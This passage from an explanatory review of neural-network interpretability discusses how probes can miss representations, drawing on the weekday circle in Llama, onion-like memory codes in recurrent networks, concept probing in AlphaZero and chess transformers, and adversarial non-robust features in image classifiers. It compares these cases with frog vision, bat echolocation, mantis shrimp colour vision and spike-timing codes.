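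Along the curve, the most probable answer changed in calendar order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes shifted to unrelated words. Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far the outputs on each path strayed from those the model gives without interference. The total for weekdays was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. When they searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, the resulting paths also bent along the curve. They concluded that the shape matters for behaviour and that interventions should follow it.

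In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the procedure at layer 2 of the same model, so that almost the whole network still had to process the edited activation. The output now changed in steps instead of smoothly. Moving along the curve had little effect near each day but changed the output quickly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes to the layer 2 activation affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days and stronger between them, which suggests that the model treats the days as separate states. They attribute Wurgaft and colleagues' smoother result to the choice of a late layer, where changes in the activation translate fairly directly into changes in output probabilities.

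They then tested whether the time of day fills the gaps between days on the circle, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days. Clock time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This suggests that the model does track the time of day, but outside the plane of the circle.

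Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that common shift, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius and seven clusters remained.

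The evidence for separate states has weaknesses, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, so low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a natural state. Having seven separate words for the days in the vocabulary also explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. And with only seven days, a discrete code is more to be expected than it would be for colour, which varies continuously and which they have not tested. The experiments on clock time are stronger because they compare two directions of equal size and only one changes the predicted hour.

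The arrangement of the days can also change with the text. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, then compared the distances between activations at the end of the prompt with the distances each order predicts. In the largest of Google's Gemma models they tested, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the normal one. When the prompt arranged the days in a tree instead, the circular structure disappeared and the activations separated by level in the tree. Smaller models followed the stated order less well or kept the normal one, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the other experiments, did not form the new arrangement at all. Activations measured at the day's own name, rather than at the end of the prompt, still reflected the normal week.

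These studies suggest that the weekday circle is a poor guide to what the model does with the seven days, even though it describes their positions well. Editing the circle has effects, but the model adds in base 10, the gaps between the days do not hold the time of day, and in some models an instruction can replace the circle with another shape. A researcher who stopped after finding the circle would have had a high probe score and a convincing picture, but would have misunderstood the calculation.

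### A memory stored in magnitudes

A linear probe can read a circle or a helix if the labels suit the shape, because each shape takes up only a few directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that a linear probe can't read, whichever directions it uses. They studied gated recurrent units, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a single list of numbers. They trained the networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with lists of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

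The smallest networks stored a given symbol along the same direction wherever it occurred, rather than reserving different directions for each position, as one would expect. They marked position by scale, adding each later symbol at a smaller scale. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest scale and subtracts it, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this process to peeling an onion.

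A toy version shows why a linear probe fails. Let the symbol A count as +1 and B as −1, and store a sequence of two symbols as the first plus a tenth of the second. The four possible sequences become

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first symbol. But the second symbol alternates between A and B along the number line, so any single cut-off gets at most three of the four sequences right. Subtracting the first symbol's value leaves 0.1 or −0.1, which identifies the second symbol without error.

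In the trained networks with 64 numbers, the linear probe failed, and so did a standard nonlinear probe that had to predict the whole sequence at once. A probe that removed one symbol at a time succeeded, as did one that Csordás and colleagues designed around the onion code, which reached 98% accuracy. This is a stronger case than Othello-GPT, because both of the usual kinds of probe failed even though the labels named exactly what the network stored. In Othello-GPT, an ordinary nonlinear probe recovered the board using the original labels.

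Csordás and colleagues confirmed the code with interventions. They tried to replace one symbol in the network's memory in three ways, each based on a different hypothesis about how the network stores the sequence. The figures are the shares of edits after which the network repeated the intended new sequence:

| Length of the network's list | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols | Same direction, different scale |
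|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for a list of 64 numbers to give each its own independent direction. Larger networks have more room, and they stored each position separately, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Yet the edits based on scale worked in them too. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because networks of every size gradually admit less new information as the sequence goes on, so the edits can imitate what the larger networks do. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the network stores information the way the edit assumes.

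Nobody has shown that a large language model uses such a code. It suits recalling items in a fixed order, but would be of little use if the network had to look up the fifth item directly. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that language models could develop something similar, because these models also have far more features than dimensions.

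## Do networks use patterns for which people have no concept?

In the cases so far, people already had words for what the network tracked, such as the owner of a disc or the day of the week. When people have no concept for a pattern, they have no name for it and so no labels for training a probe. Researchers have looked for such patterns mainly in chess programs, which play better than any person, and in image classifiers, which can react to changes in a photograph that people don't notice. Chess suits the search well because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position.

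### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and training adjusts the network to predict the move probabilities the search produces and the final result of the game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted linear probes to each of its 20 blocks of layers, at many points during the network's training.

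The researchers took their labels from computer code. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, calculates scores for properties such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote functions for another 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Most probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. After about 32,000 of the million training steps, many probes' scores rose quickly, although the network had not been trained on human games.

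In the trained network, the probes' scores typically rose until about the tenth block and then stayed level. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select a move or compute features outside their list of concepts. The scores are consistent with both, so half of the network could be computing features for which the researchers had no labels.

Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the total value of the pieces) also became harder to read from AlphaZero's activations late in training, as AlphaZero became stronger. The network may have been moving away from human ideas, or, as the errors of another probe suggest, it may have been accounting for familiar things that Stockfish's scores leave out. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's chances much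 higher than Stockfish did, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's formula counts the queen because it is still on the board, whereas the network's activations seem to take the capture into account. If so, the label differs from what the network represents only by leaving out a capture, which any beginner understands.

In the first version of their study (2021), McGrath and colleagues write that the reconstruction of human concepts tends to be incomplete. They also stress that the probes measure correlation, not whether AlphaZero uses the concepts.

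### Searching for concepts that only the machine has

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, with a peer-reviewed version in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that probes built on human concepts miss. They call human knowledge of chess H and the knowledge encoded in the machine M. A probe with human labels can find only what is in the overlap, M∩H, such as the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Schut and colleagues looked instead for M−H, the machine's knowledge that people lack. Their example from Go is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

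Before searching for individual concepts, the researchers checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran positions from both through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered at each layer. AlphaZero's games covered more directions in the last layer of the main network and in a layer involved in choosing the move. The raw positions from its games covered fewer directions than those from human games, so the difference was not simply due to more varied positions. The researchers therefore searched these two layers for concepts.

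To find a concept without labels, they used AlphaZero's own preferences. In a given position, the search picks one line of play and rejects others. At each step t, let z⁺ be the network's activation for the chosen line and z⁻ its activation for a rejected one. The method looks for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero, so v contains little beyond what distinguishes the two lines. (In practice the two sides must differ by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.)

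Suppose a layer has two numbers. The chosen line produces (2, 5) and then (3, 5), and the rejected line produces (1, 5) and then (1, 6). The vector (1, 0) meets the conditions because 2 is greater than 1 and 3 is greater than 1. The vector (0, 1) does not, because at the second step 5 is less than 6. So whatever the first number measures may be the reason for the choice. Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, which rules out more vectors. They also reversed the inequality to find what a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

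The method works only if a concept is a straight direction, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the vectors it finds are also useless, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability:** For each vector, they collected positions whose best lines satisfy the same conditions and trained another network, one that did not yet know the concept, on some of them. They kept the vector if this helped the student network play similar positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
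- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept it if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This filter removed a further 27.1%.

About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares a concept with positions from human games, not with what people know. It could therefore count a plan as new when grandmasters understand it but their opponents rarely let them carry it out.

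One surviving concept appears in a position where White's strongest pieces are aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues call this the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that such labels are hard to write without oversimplifying.

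### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first chose moves in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave no definitions, so the players had to work out each concept from examples.

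All four players chose AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson. One player's rate rose from 0% to 42%, and the others' rose from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Since each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, a single puzzle changed a score by at least four percentage points, and the smallest gain could be due to one or two puzzles. There was also no comparison group, so the players may simply have learned that the obvious move was usually wrong in this test, which would raise their scores even if they had learned no particular concept. The 2025 version of the study appropriately says only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

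The Lichess post also objects that the players may have known the concept but miscalculated. In one puzzle, the natural move develops a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing one square, then retreats it to the same place. Strong players know this trick. It is worth playing here because of a variation several moves later, in which White is better if the pawn has advanced and much worse if it has not. A grandmaster who overlooks that variation will choose the wrong move despite understanding the idea. AlphaZero's search helps choose the lines from which the method extracts its concepts, which is consistent with this objection.

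### Was a teachable concept ever non-human?

If a grandmaster can learn a concept from a few examples, it can't be far from what grandmasters already know. Schut and colleagues relied on this when they chose top players for their study. They reasoned that guidance can take a learner a little beyond what they can do alone, and that AlphaZero's concepts might lie in that range for the best players. They also report that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. Their definition of superhuman knowledge (M−H) includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, so a concept can belong to it even if people know all its parts.

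Probing depends on whether people had labels for a concept when they trained the probe, more than on whether they could ever form the concept. Nobody had labels for the concept behind the queen's retreat, so a researcher working through Stockfish's concepts would not have tested for it. The researcher might still have found traces of such a concept. Schut and colleagues compared the concepts they discovered with human ones and found that the concept behind the bishop puzzle was closely related to recapturing pieces and to White's advantage in space. Probes for those two concepts could score well without revealing that AlphaZero also uses a particular combination of them.

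The study can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people could never learn, because its filter removes anything the student network fails to learn from examples. The discarded 97.6% may be mostly noise, but it could also include useful concepts that are too complicated to teach this way. So the evidence supports the modest claim that the network uses patterns that people had not named but could learn.

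### Why do human concepts fade in a chess transformer?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make the stronger claim that a chess network's early layers represent chess much as people do, while its deeper layers develop "alien" representations. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50%.

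A simpler explanation is that the network discards the information. Its last layers only need to judge moves, and once the network has factored in who controls the centre, it no longer needs to store that separately. The deep layers would then contain less about the centre, but they wouldn't have replaced it with patterns for which people have no concept.

The information could also still be there, in a form or place that the probes can't read. Two of the three probes used only the activation at the token for the move, one of 79 tokens, so they would miss anything stored at the other 78. The third probe used all the tokens, and its accuracy also fell with depth, which might seem to rule this out. Its formula is

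S(R) = σ(v₂ · ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

where R is the table of all 79 activations and v₁ has one weight per token. The probe therefore blends the 79 activations into a single list before classifying it, and uses the same blend for every position. It can't take one fact from one token and a different fact from another.

This probe also performed worse than it should have. If v₁ puts all its weight on the move token and b₁ is large enough that ReLU never sets a value to zero, the formula reduces to an ordinary linear probe. It should therefore be able to match the linear probe, but it scored 57–67% on standard chess positions, where the linear probe scored 71–82%. The probe must have been fitted poorly, perhaps because it had too few examples or because the training penalised large weights. Each activation has 1,024 numbers, but the labelled positions came from a suite of only 1,500, and the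 six concepts cover only part of that suite. With so little data, a probe could easily miss a weak signal, and a concept's signal may well weaken as information about the move takes up more of the activation.

Training a more flexible probe on all the tokens at layer 15, with many more labelled positions, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the probe succeeded, the information had changed format or location; otherwise, the network had more likely discarded it. To show that the representations are alien, researchers would need to find a property that the deep layers use and that human concepts don't predict, then show that editing it changes the network's move. Lomasov and colleagues did not perform any interventions.

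They also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. Accuracy fell, which they interpret as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding concepts. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points for probes trained on standard chess. Accuracy would also fall if the probes had picked up accidental features of a small training set.

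A chess transformer can choose moves without losing human concepts in its later layers. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 172 concepts on Maia-2, a model that predicts which move a human player of a given skill level would make. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of its two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. The comparison with chess transformers in which concepts fade is limited because Maia-2 learned from human games and has few layers in which a concept could fade. A program can also compute the concept labels exactly, unlike expert judgements about strategy.

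A high probe score reveals little about a network's choices. When Jiao and colleagues set the skill level to beginner, Maia-2 played much worse but the probe scores barely changed. They then retrained only the output layer, using positions in which the model blunders at low skill settings and finds the best move at high ones. At the lowest settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model had enough information to find these moves but had not been using it to choose them.

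Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine, is a closer comparison with AlphaZero because it also learned by playing against itself. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations at each layer to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In one puzzle, it favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, before settling on the correct knight sacrifice. Its playing strength increased most in the final layers, where, on Lomasov and colleagues' account, its ideas should be least human. Yet Sandmann and colleagues could describe much of the change in those layers with human concepts, as a shift towards safe play.

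In some puzzles, the middle layers had found a winning sacrifice and the final layers replaced it with a safer move. When the researchers edited the activations to counteract the preference for safety, the network played the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. This is causal evidence that a human concept, safety, describes part of what the deep layers do. But reading each layer always produces a chess move, which people can usually describe in familiar terms, so this method is unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar variable behind the move.

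*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) also gives little support to the idea that stronger play relies on concepts that are less human. Litman raised the skill setting of Maia-3, a later model that imitates human players, from 700 to 2,500 on the Elo scale of playing strength. He switched off each attention head in turn to measure where the network computes a given move. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth of this computation increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network. Even bad moves depended on deeper layers at higher settings, but the effect was largest for knight forks, a named tactic that beginners learn.

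### Photographs with the wrong labels

The most direct evidence for patterns that people can't see comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these alterations often change real patterns that help to identify objects in ordinary photographs.

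To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier trained on it. For each photograph they picked a class at random, adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier chose that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture that a person would still plainly see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

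The training labels would look random to a person, so the new network should have scored about 10%. It scored 63.3%, while a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a set of larger photographs in nine classes, the scores were 87.9% and 96.6%. The small changes must have contained patterns associated with the new labels, and those patterns also occur in ordinary photographs.

The adjustments might have added faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ears. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues ran another version of the experiment in which they always changed the label to the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would now label ordinary cats as deer and do worse than guessing. The new networks still scored 43.7% on the small photographs and 64.4% on the larger ones.

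Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f assigns a number to each image x. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst allowed small change to each image. They call features that are useful but not robustly useful "non-robust".

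A feature can reliably predict an image's class even if people can't see it. Suppose each image has 40,000 pixels, and each pixel contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a shift of 0.01 × y, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Nobody could see so small a shift in any one pixel. But the shifts in all the pixels add up to 400 × y, while the noise adds up to a random amount with a standard deviation of only 200, so the sign of the total gives the right class about 98% of the time. If an adversary moves every pixel by 0.02 in the opposite direction, the shift becomes −0.01 × y and the same rule is wrong about 98% of the time. A network that adds up the pixels would perform well but be easy to fool, and a person looking at the images would not understand why it was right or wrong.

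### Are these patterns features or artefacts?

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, image classifiers routinely use patterns that nobody has labels for. Probes for stripes, fur and ears would miss them. Unlike the AlphaZero probes, this work also provides evidence that the network uses the patterns, because changing them changes the classifier's answer.

*Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that this explanation does not cover every case. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he relabelled them and trained a new network on them, it learned nothing that worked on ordinary photographs. In reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, but argued that their failure to transfer supports the link between useful patterns and transfer. So a network's vulnerability to small changes does not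 by itself show that it uses a pattern for which people have no concept. A researcher also has to show that the pattern predicts something in new images.

Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the patterns are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Ilyas and colleagues had trained their networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues tried the same patterns with methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns lost most of their value, while visible features remained useful. The researchers conclude that these non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. This makes the patterns less likely to be deep properties of the photographed objects. But a particular classifier may still use a shortcut, and someone trying to predict that classifier's mistakes would need to know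 about it.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests a third possibility besides bugs and features, that the patterns may be artefacts produced by the interaction between the image and the way the network processes it. A lens flare in a photograph comes from light interacting with the lens. It is neither an object in the scene nor a sign that the camera is broken. It can mislead a viewer who mistakes it for an object, but a viewer who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, a pattern can predict the right answer without corresponding to any property of cats or dogs that a biologist should investigate.

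Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes comes from storing more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so many small changes to an image can add up to a large signal for something that isn't there. In small artificial networks, reducing the overlap made the networks harder to fool, and training them to resist small changes reduced the overlap. In an ordinary image classifier, the researchers tested only whether such training reduced the overlap, and found that it did. If overlap is the main cause of the vulnerability, many adversarial changes exploit features that people may already have names for, so using these changes to list the concepts people lack would make the list too long.

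A pattern may also be real and useful but impossible for people to recognise. Boge (2024) considers what this would mean for science in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed on their test data through subtle features that fail elsewhere. Boge describes the opposite case, in which a network trained on a vast scientific dataset learns features that hold up on new data but that no person has a concept to identify. The network's predictions would improve without improving scientists' understanding.

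Boge illustrates the risk with AlphaFold2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In a 2020 competition, about two-thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Boge also quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote in January 2020 that an earlier version, AlphaFold, had improved predictions without directly improving understanding of how sequence determines shape. The network may use concepts unknown to people, or it may combine familiar chemistry in a calculation too long for people to follow. To find out, researchers would have to look inside such models without choosing in advance which concepts to look for, as some have begun to do with models trained on biological data.

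## What do animal senses and brains show?

Neuroscientists had to choose what to look for long before anyone probed an artificial network. They show an animal a spot of light or play it a tone and look for nerve cells that respond. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the probe to brain studies of the early 2000s, in which researchers trained models to identify what a person was seeing from recorded brain activity. In some of the older biological cases, later researchers have found what earlier ones missed.

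### A frog's eye and a spot of light

Physiologists once studied the eye mainly by shining small spots of light on it. Hartline did this with frogs and found that some optic nerve fibres fired when the light came on, some when it went off, and some briefly at both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that such findings could be accurate but misleading, because a spot of light has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and a fibre might respond to any of these.

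They recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve and from the fibres' endings in the brain. The frog faced the inside of a grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, on which the researchers moved objects with magnets. They found four main groups of fibres, each covering a patch of the visual field. (The full moon is about half a degree wide.)

| Group | What makes the fibre fire | Width of the patch |
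|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge that enters the patch, even after it stops | About 2° |
| Convexity detectors | A small dark object with a curved or pointed outline | Somewhat larger |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any edge, but only while it moves | About 12° |
| Dimming detectors | A fall in brightness | About 15° |

The convexity detectors impressed Lettvin and colleagues most. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, but they responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. The response disappeared when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. The fibres did not respond to a large dark square that entered edge first, but responded well when it entered corner first.

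Hartline's categories correspond to the other three groups. A spot of light would have been a poor way to find the convexity detectors, because they ignore changes in general brightness and barely respond to objects lighter than their background. Lettvin and colleagues compare the problem to decoding the messages of a man who watches clouds for a weather station. If his code has words only for types of cloud, flashing lights at him won't reveal what the words mean.

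This is a label mismatch, and the researchers corrected it by considering what a frog needs to see. A frog will starve among motionless food but leap at almost any small moving object. The match between fibres and behaviour is suggestive, but Lettvin and colleagues did not alter the fibres' activity to see whether the frog's behaviour changed. Work on salamanders, which are related to frogs, shows why the match might not be so simple. Salamanders prefer to attack long horizontal shapes that move horizontally. The review *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* reports that neurons recorded in a visual area of the salamander's brain had many different shape preferences, which generally did not match the animal's own.

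### Two sounds and the gap between them

A bat judges an object's distance from the time its call takes to return as an echo. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second and has to cover the distance twice, so the formula is

distance = 340 × delay / 2

and a delay of 10 milliseconds means that the object is 1.7 metres away. Bats can distinguish distances that differ by less than a centimetre, or about 60 millionths of a second of delay, according to *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain*.

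*Processing of Natural Echolocation Sequences in the Inferior Colliculus* explains that neurons tuned to echo delay in the mustached bat's midbrain usually respond to a call followed by an echo, but little or not at all to either sound alone. A researcher who played one sound at a time would conclude that these neurons do almost nothing.

*Principles of auditory information-processing* (Suga, 1989) describes neurons in the same species that respond strongly only to certain pairs of tones. If a bat calls with tones of 30 and 60 kilohertz while flying towards a wall at 5 metres per second, its movement raises the pitch of the echo, so the 60-kilohertz tone returns at about 61.8 kilohertz. The neurons respond when the lower tone is paired with a raised higher one. How strongly they fire depends on how far the higher tone is from an exact multiple of the lower one, and that difference depends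 on the bat's speed relative to the object.

Distance and relative speed are familiar quantities, even though people cannot hear them as a bat does. A physicist can calculate echo delay without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Suga argues elsewhere that hearing evolved to process the sounds most important to a species' survival, which gives researchers a way to guess which variables to look for.

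Testing for the right variable did not guarantee a strong signal. For almost four decades, researchers had studied distance tuning mainly by playing pairs of artificial sounds to bats that could not move freely. Beetz, Hechavarría and Kössl (2016), in *Temporal tuning in the bat auditory cortex is sharper*, compared isolated pairs with natural sequences of calls and echoes, and found that neurons extracted distance more precisely from the natural sequences. Some midbrain neurons respond only weakly to most sounds, so a test for echo delay that used the wrong stimuli could have missed them. *Active Listening for Spatial Orientation in a Complex Auditory Scene* describes how sequences timed like those of a hunting bat revealed these neurons' tuning to delay.

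When people judge other minds, they may define an ability by the way humans exercise it, a bias Buckner warns against in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. For example, they may assume that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map of their surroundings, but bats and dolphins might build one from echoes.

### Twelve colour receptors and poor colour discrimination

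Mantis shrimp seem to be the clearest example of an animal that senses the world very differently from people. Their eyes have twelve types of colour receptor, compared with three in people and two to four in most animals. One might guess that they distinguish far more colours than people do.

Thoen, How and colleagues tested this in *A Different Form of Color Vision in Mantis Shrimp* (2014). Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You've Been Told* describes the experiment. The researchers trained small groups of mantis shrimp to recognise a colour, then made them choose between that colour and one whose wavelength differed by 5 to 100 nanometres. The animals did surprisingly badly. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, compare the smallest differences that various animals can detect, which vary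 across the spectrum:

| Animal | Smallest detectable difference in wavelength |
|---|---|
| Mantis shrimp | 15–25 nm |
| Honeybee | 5–20 nm |
| Goldfish | 3–20 nm |
| Human | 1–8 nm |
| Butterfly | Less than 1 nm to 15 nm |

The poor result makes sense if mantis shrimp do not compare signals from their receptors as people do. Human colour vision depends on differences between the signals of overlapping receptors. These differences change smoothly with wavelength, so three receptors are enough for fine distinctions. Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimp identify a colour by which receptors respond most. If twelve receptors divided 300 to 700 nanometres equally, each would cover about 33 nanometres, and lights of 505 and 530 nanometres would fall in the same band. Such a system would be coarse but could work quickly with little processing. Science News' *Mantis shrimp's bizarre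 visual system may save brainpower* quotes a vision scientist who suggests that it suits an animal with a small brain.

Later experiments complicated this explanation. If mantis shrimp used only the pattern of active receptors, pale colours should look much like grey to them. Streets, England and Marshall (2022) found in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* that the shrimp could distinguish both pale and strong colours from grey, and often did better with the pale ones. The shrimp also performed worse the longer they spent under artificial light, so laboratory conditions may have affected earlier results.

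Wang and Marshall then trained mantis shrimp to choose a coloured object over grey ones and repeated the test under coloured light. They expected animals that compare receptors to still succeed and animals that only sort light into bands to fail. The mantis shrimp succeeded under red and green light but struggled under blue, perhaps because the blue object contrasted too little with the grey ones. Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimp combine the two methods.

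By counting receptors, researchers learned what information enters the eye but not what the animal does with it. Similarly, decoding a property from a network does not show that the network uses it. Streets and colleagues write that it remains unclear why animals with so many receptors distinguish colours so poorly. People can nonetheless state and test the candidate explanations.

### What a count of spikes misses

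A nerve cell signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and researchers often summarise its activity by counting the spikes in a period. Suppose one cell produces spikes at 0, 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds and another at 0, 5, 20 and 25. Both produce four spikes and differ only in timing, so no probe trained on the counts could distinguish them.

Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, collect evidence that timing carries information in almost every sense. In one example, researchers recorded from 51 fibres in the auditory nerve of cats while playing a synthetic vowel with a pitch of 80 cycles per second, so its waveform repeated every 12.5 milliseconds. They pooled the intervals between spikes from all the fibres, ignoring which fibre each interval came from. The distribution of pooled intervals had a peak at 12.5 milliseconds, so the pitch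 was available from timing alone.

Spike timing can also explain a pitch that matches none of the sound's components. If a tone of 640 cycles per second grows louder and softer 160 times a second, the sound has components at 480, 640 and 800, but people hear a strong pitch at 160. A researcher looking for activity in the fibres that respond best to 160 could miss this pitch, but the intervals between spikes in the other fibres predict it.

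*Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* reports that neurons in the bat's cortex can carry information about an echo's spectral shape in how long they take to respond and how closely together they fire. The echoes in the study imitated reflections from surfaces 2.72 and 5.44 millimetres apart. These reflections arrive 16 and 32 millionths of a second apart, far less than the delays of 2 to 20 milliseconds to which the known delay-tuned neurons respond.

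These results might show only that timing can be decoded. Cariani and Baker therefore require causal evidence before they accept a code as established, and there is some. Certain patterns of flickering black-and-white light make people see colours, and electrical stimulation with the same timing produces the same colours. Appropriately timed stimulation has also produced sensations of pitch, taste and pain. They favour the view that timing may be as fundamental as which cells fire, but the evidence for particular codes varies between the senses.

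For most neural networks the comparison is indirect, because their activations are lists of numbers with no spike times. But the choice of a probe's input can still discard information, just as counting spikes discards their timing. For example, the chess probes that read a single token leave out the activations at every other token.

### Places, faces and mixtures

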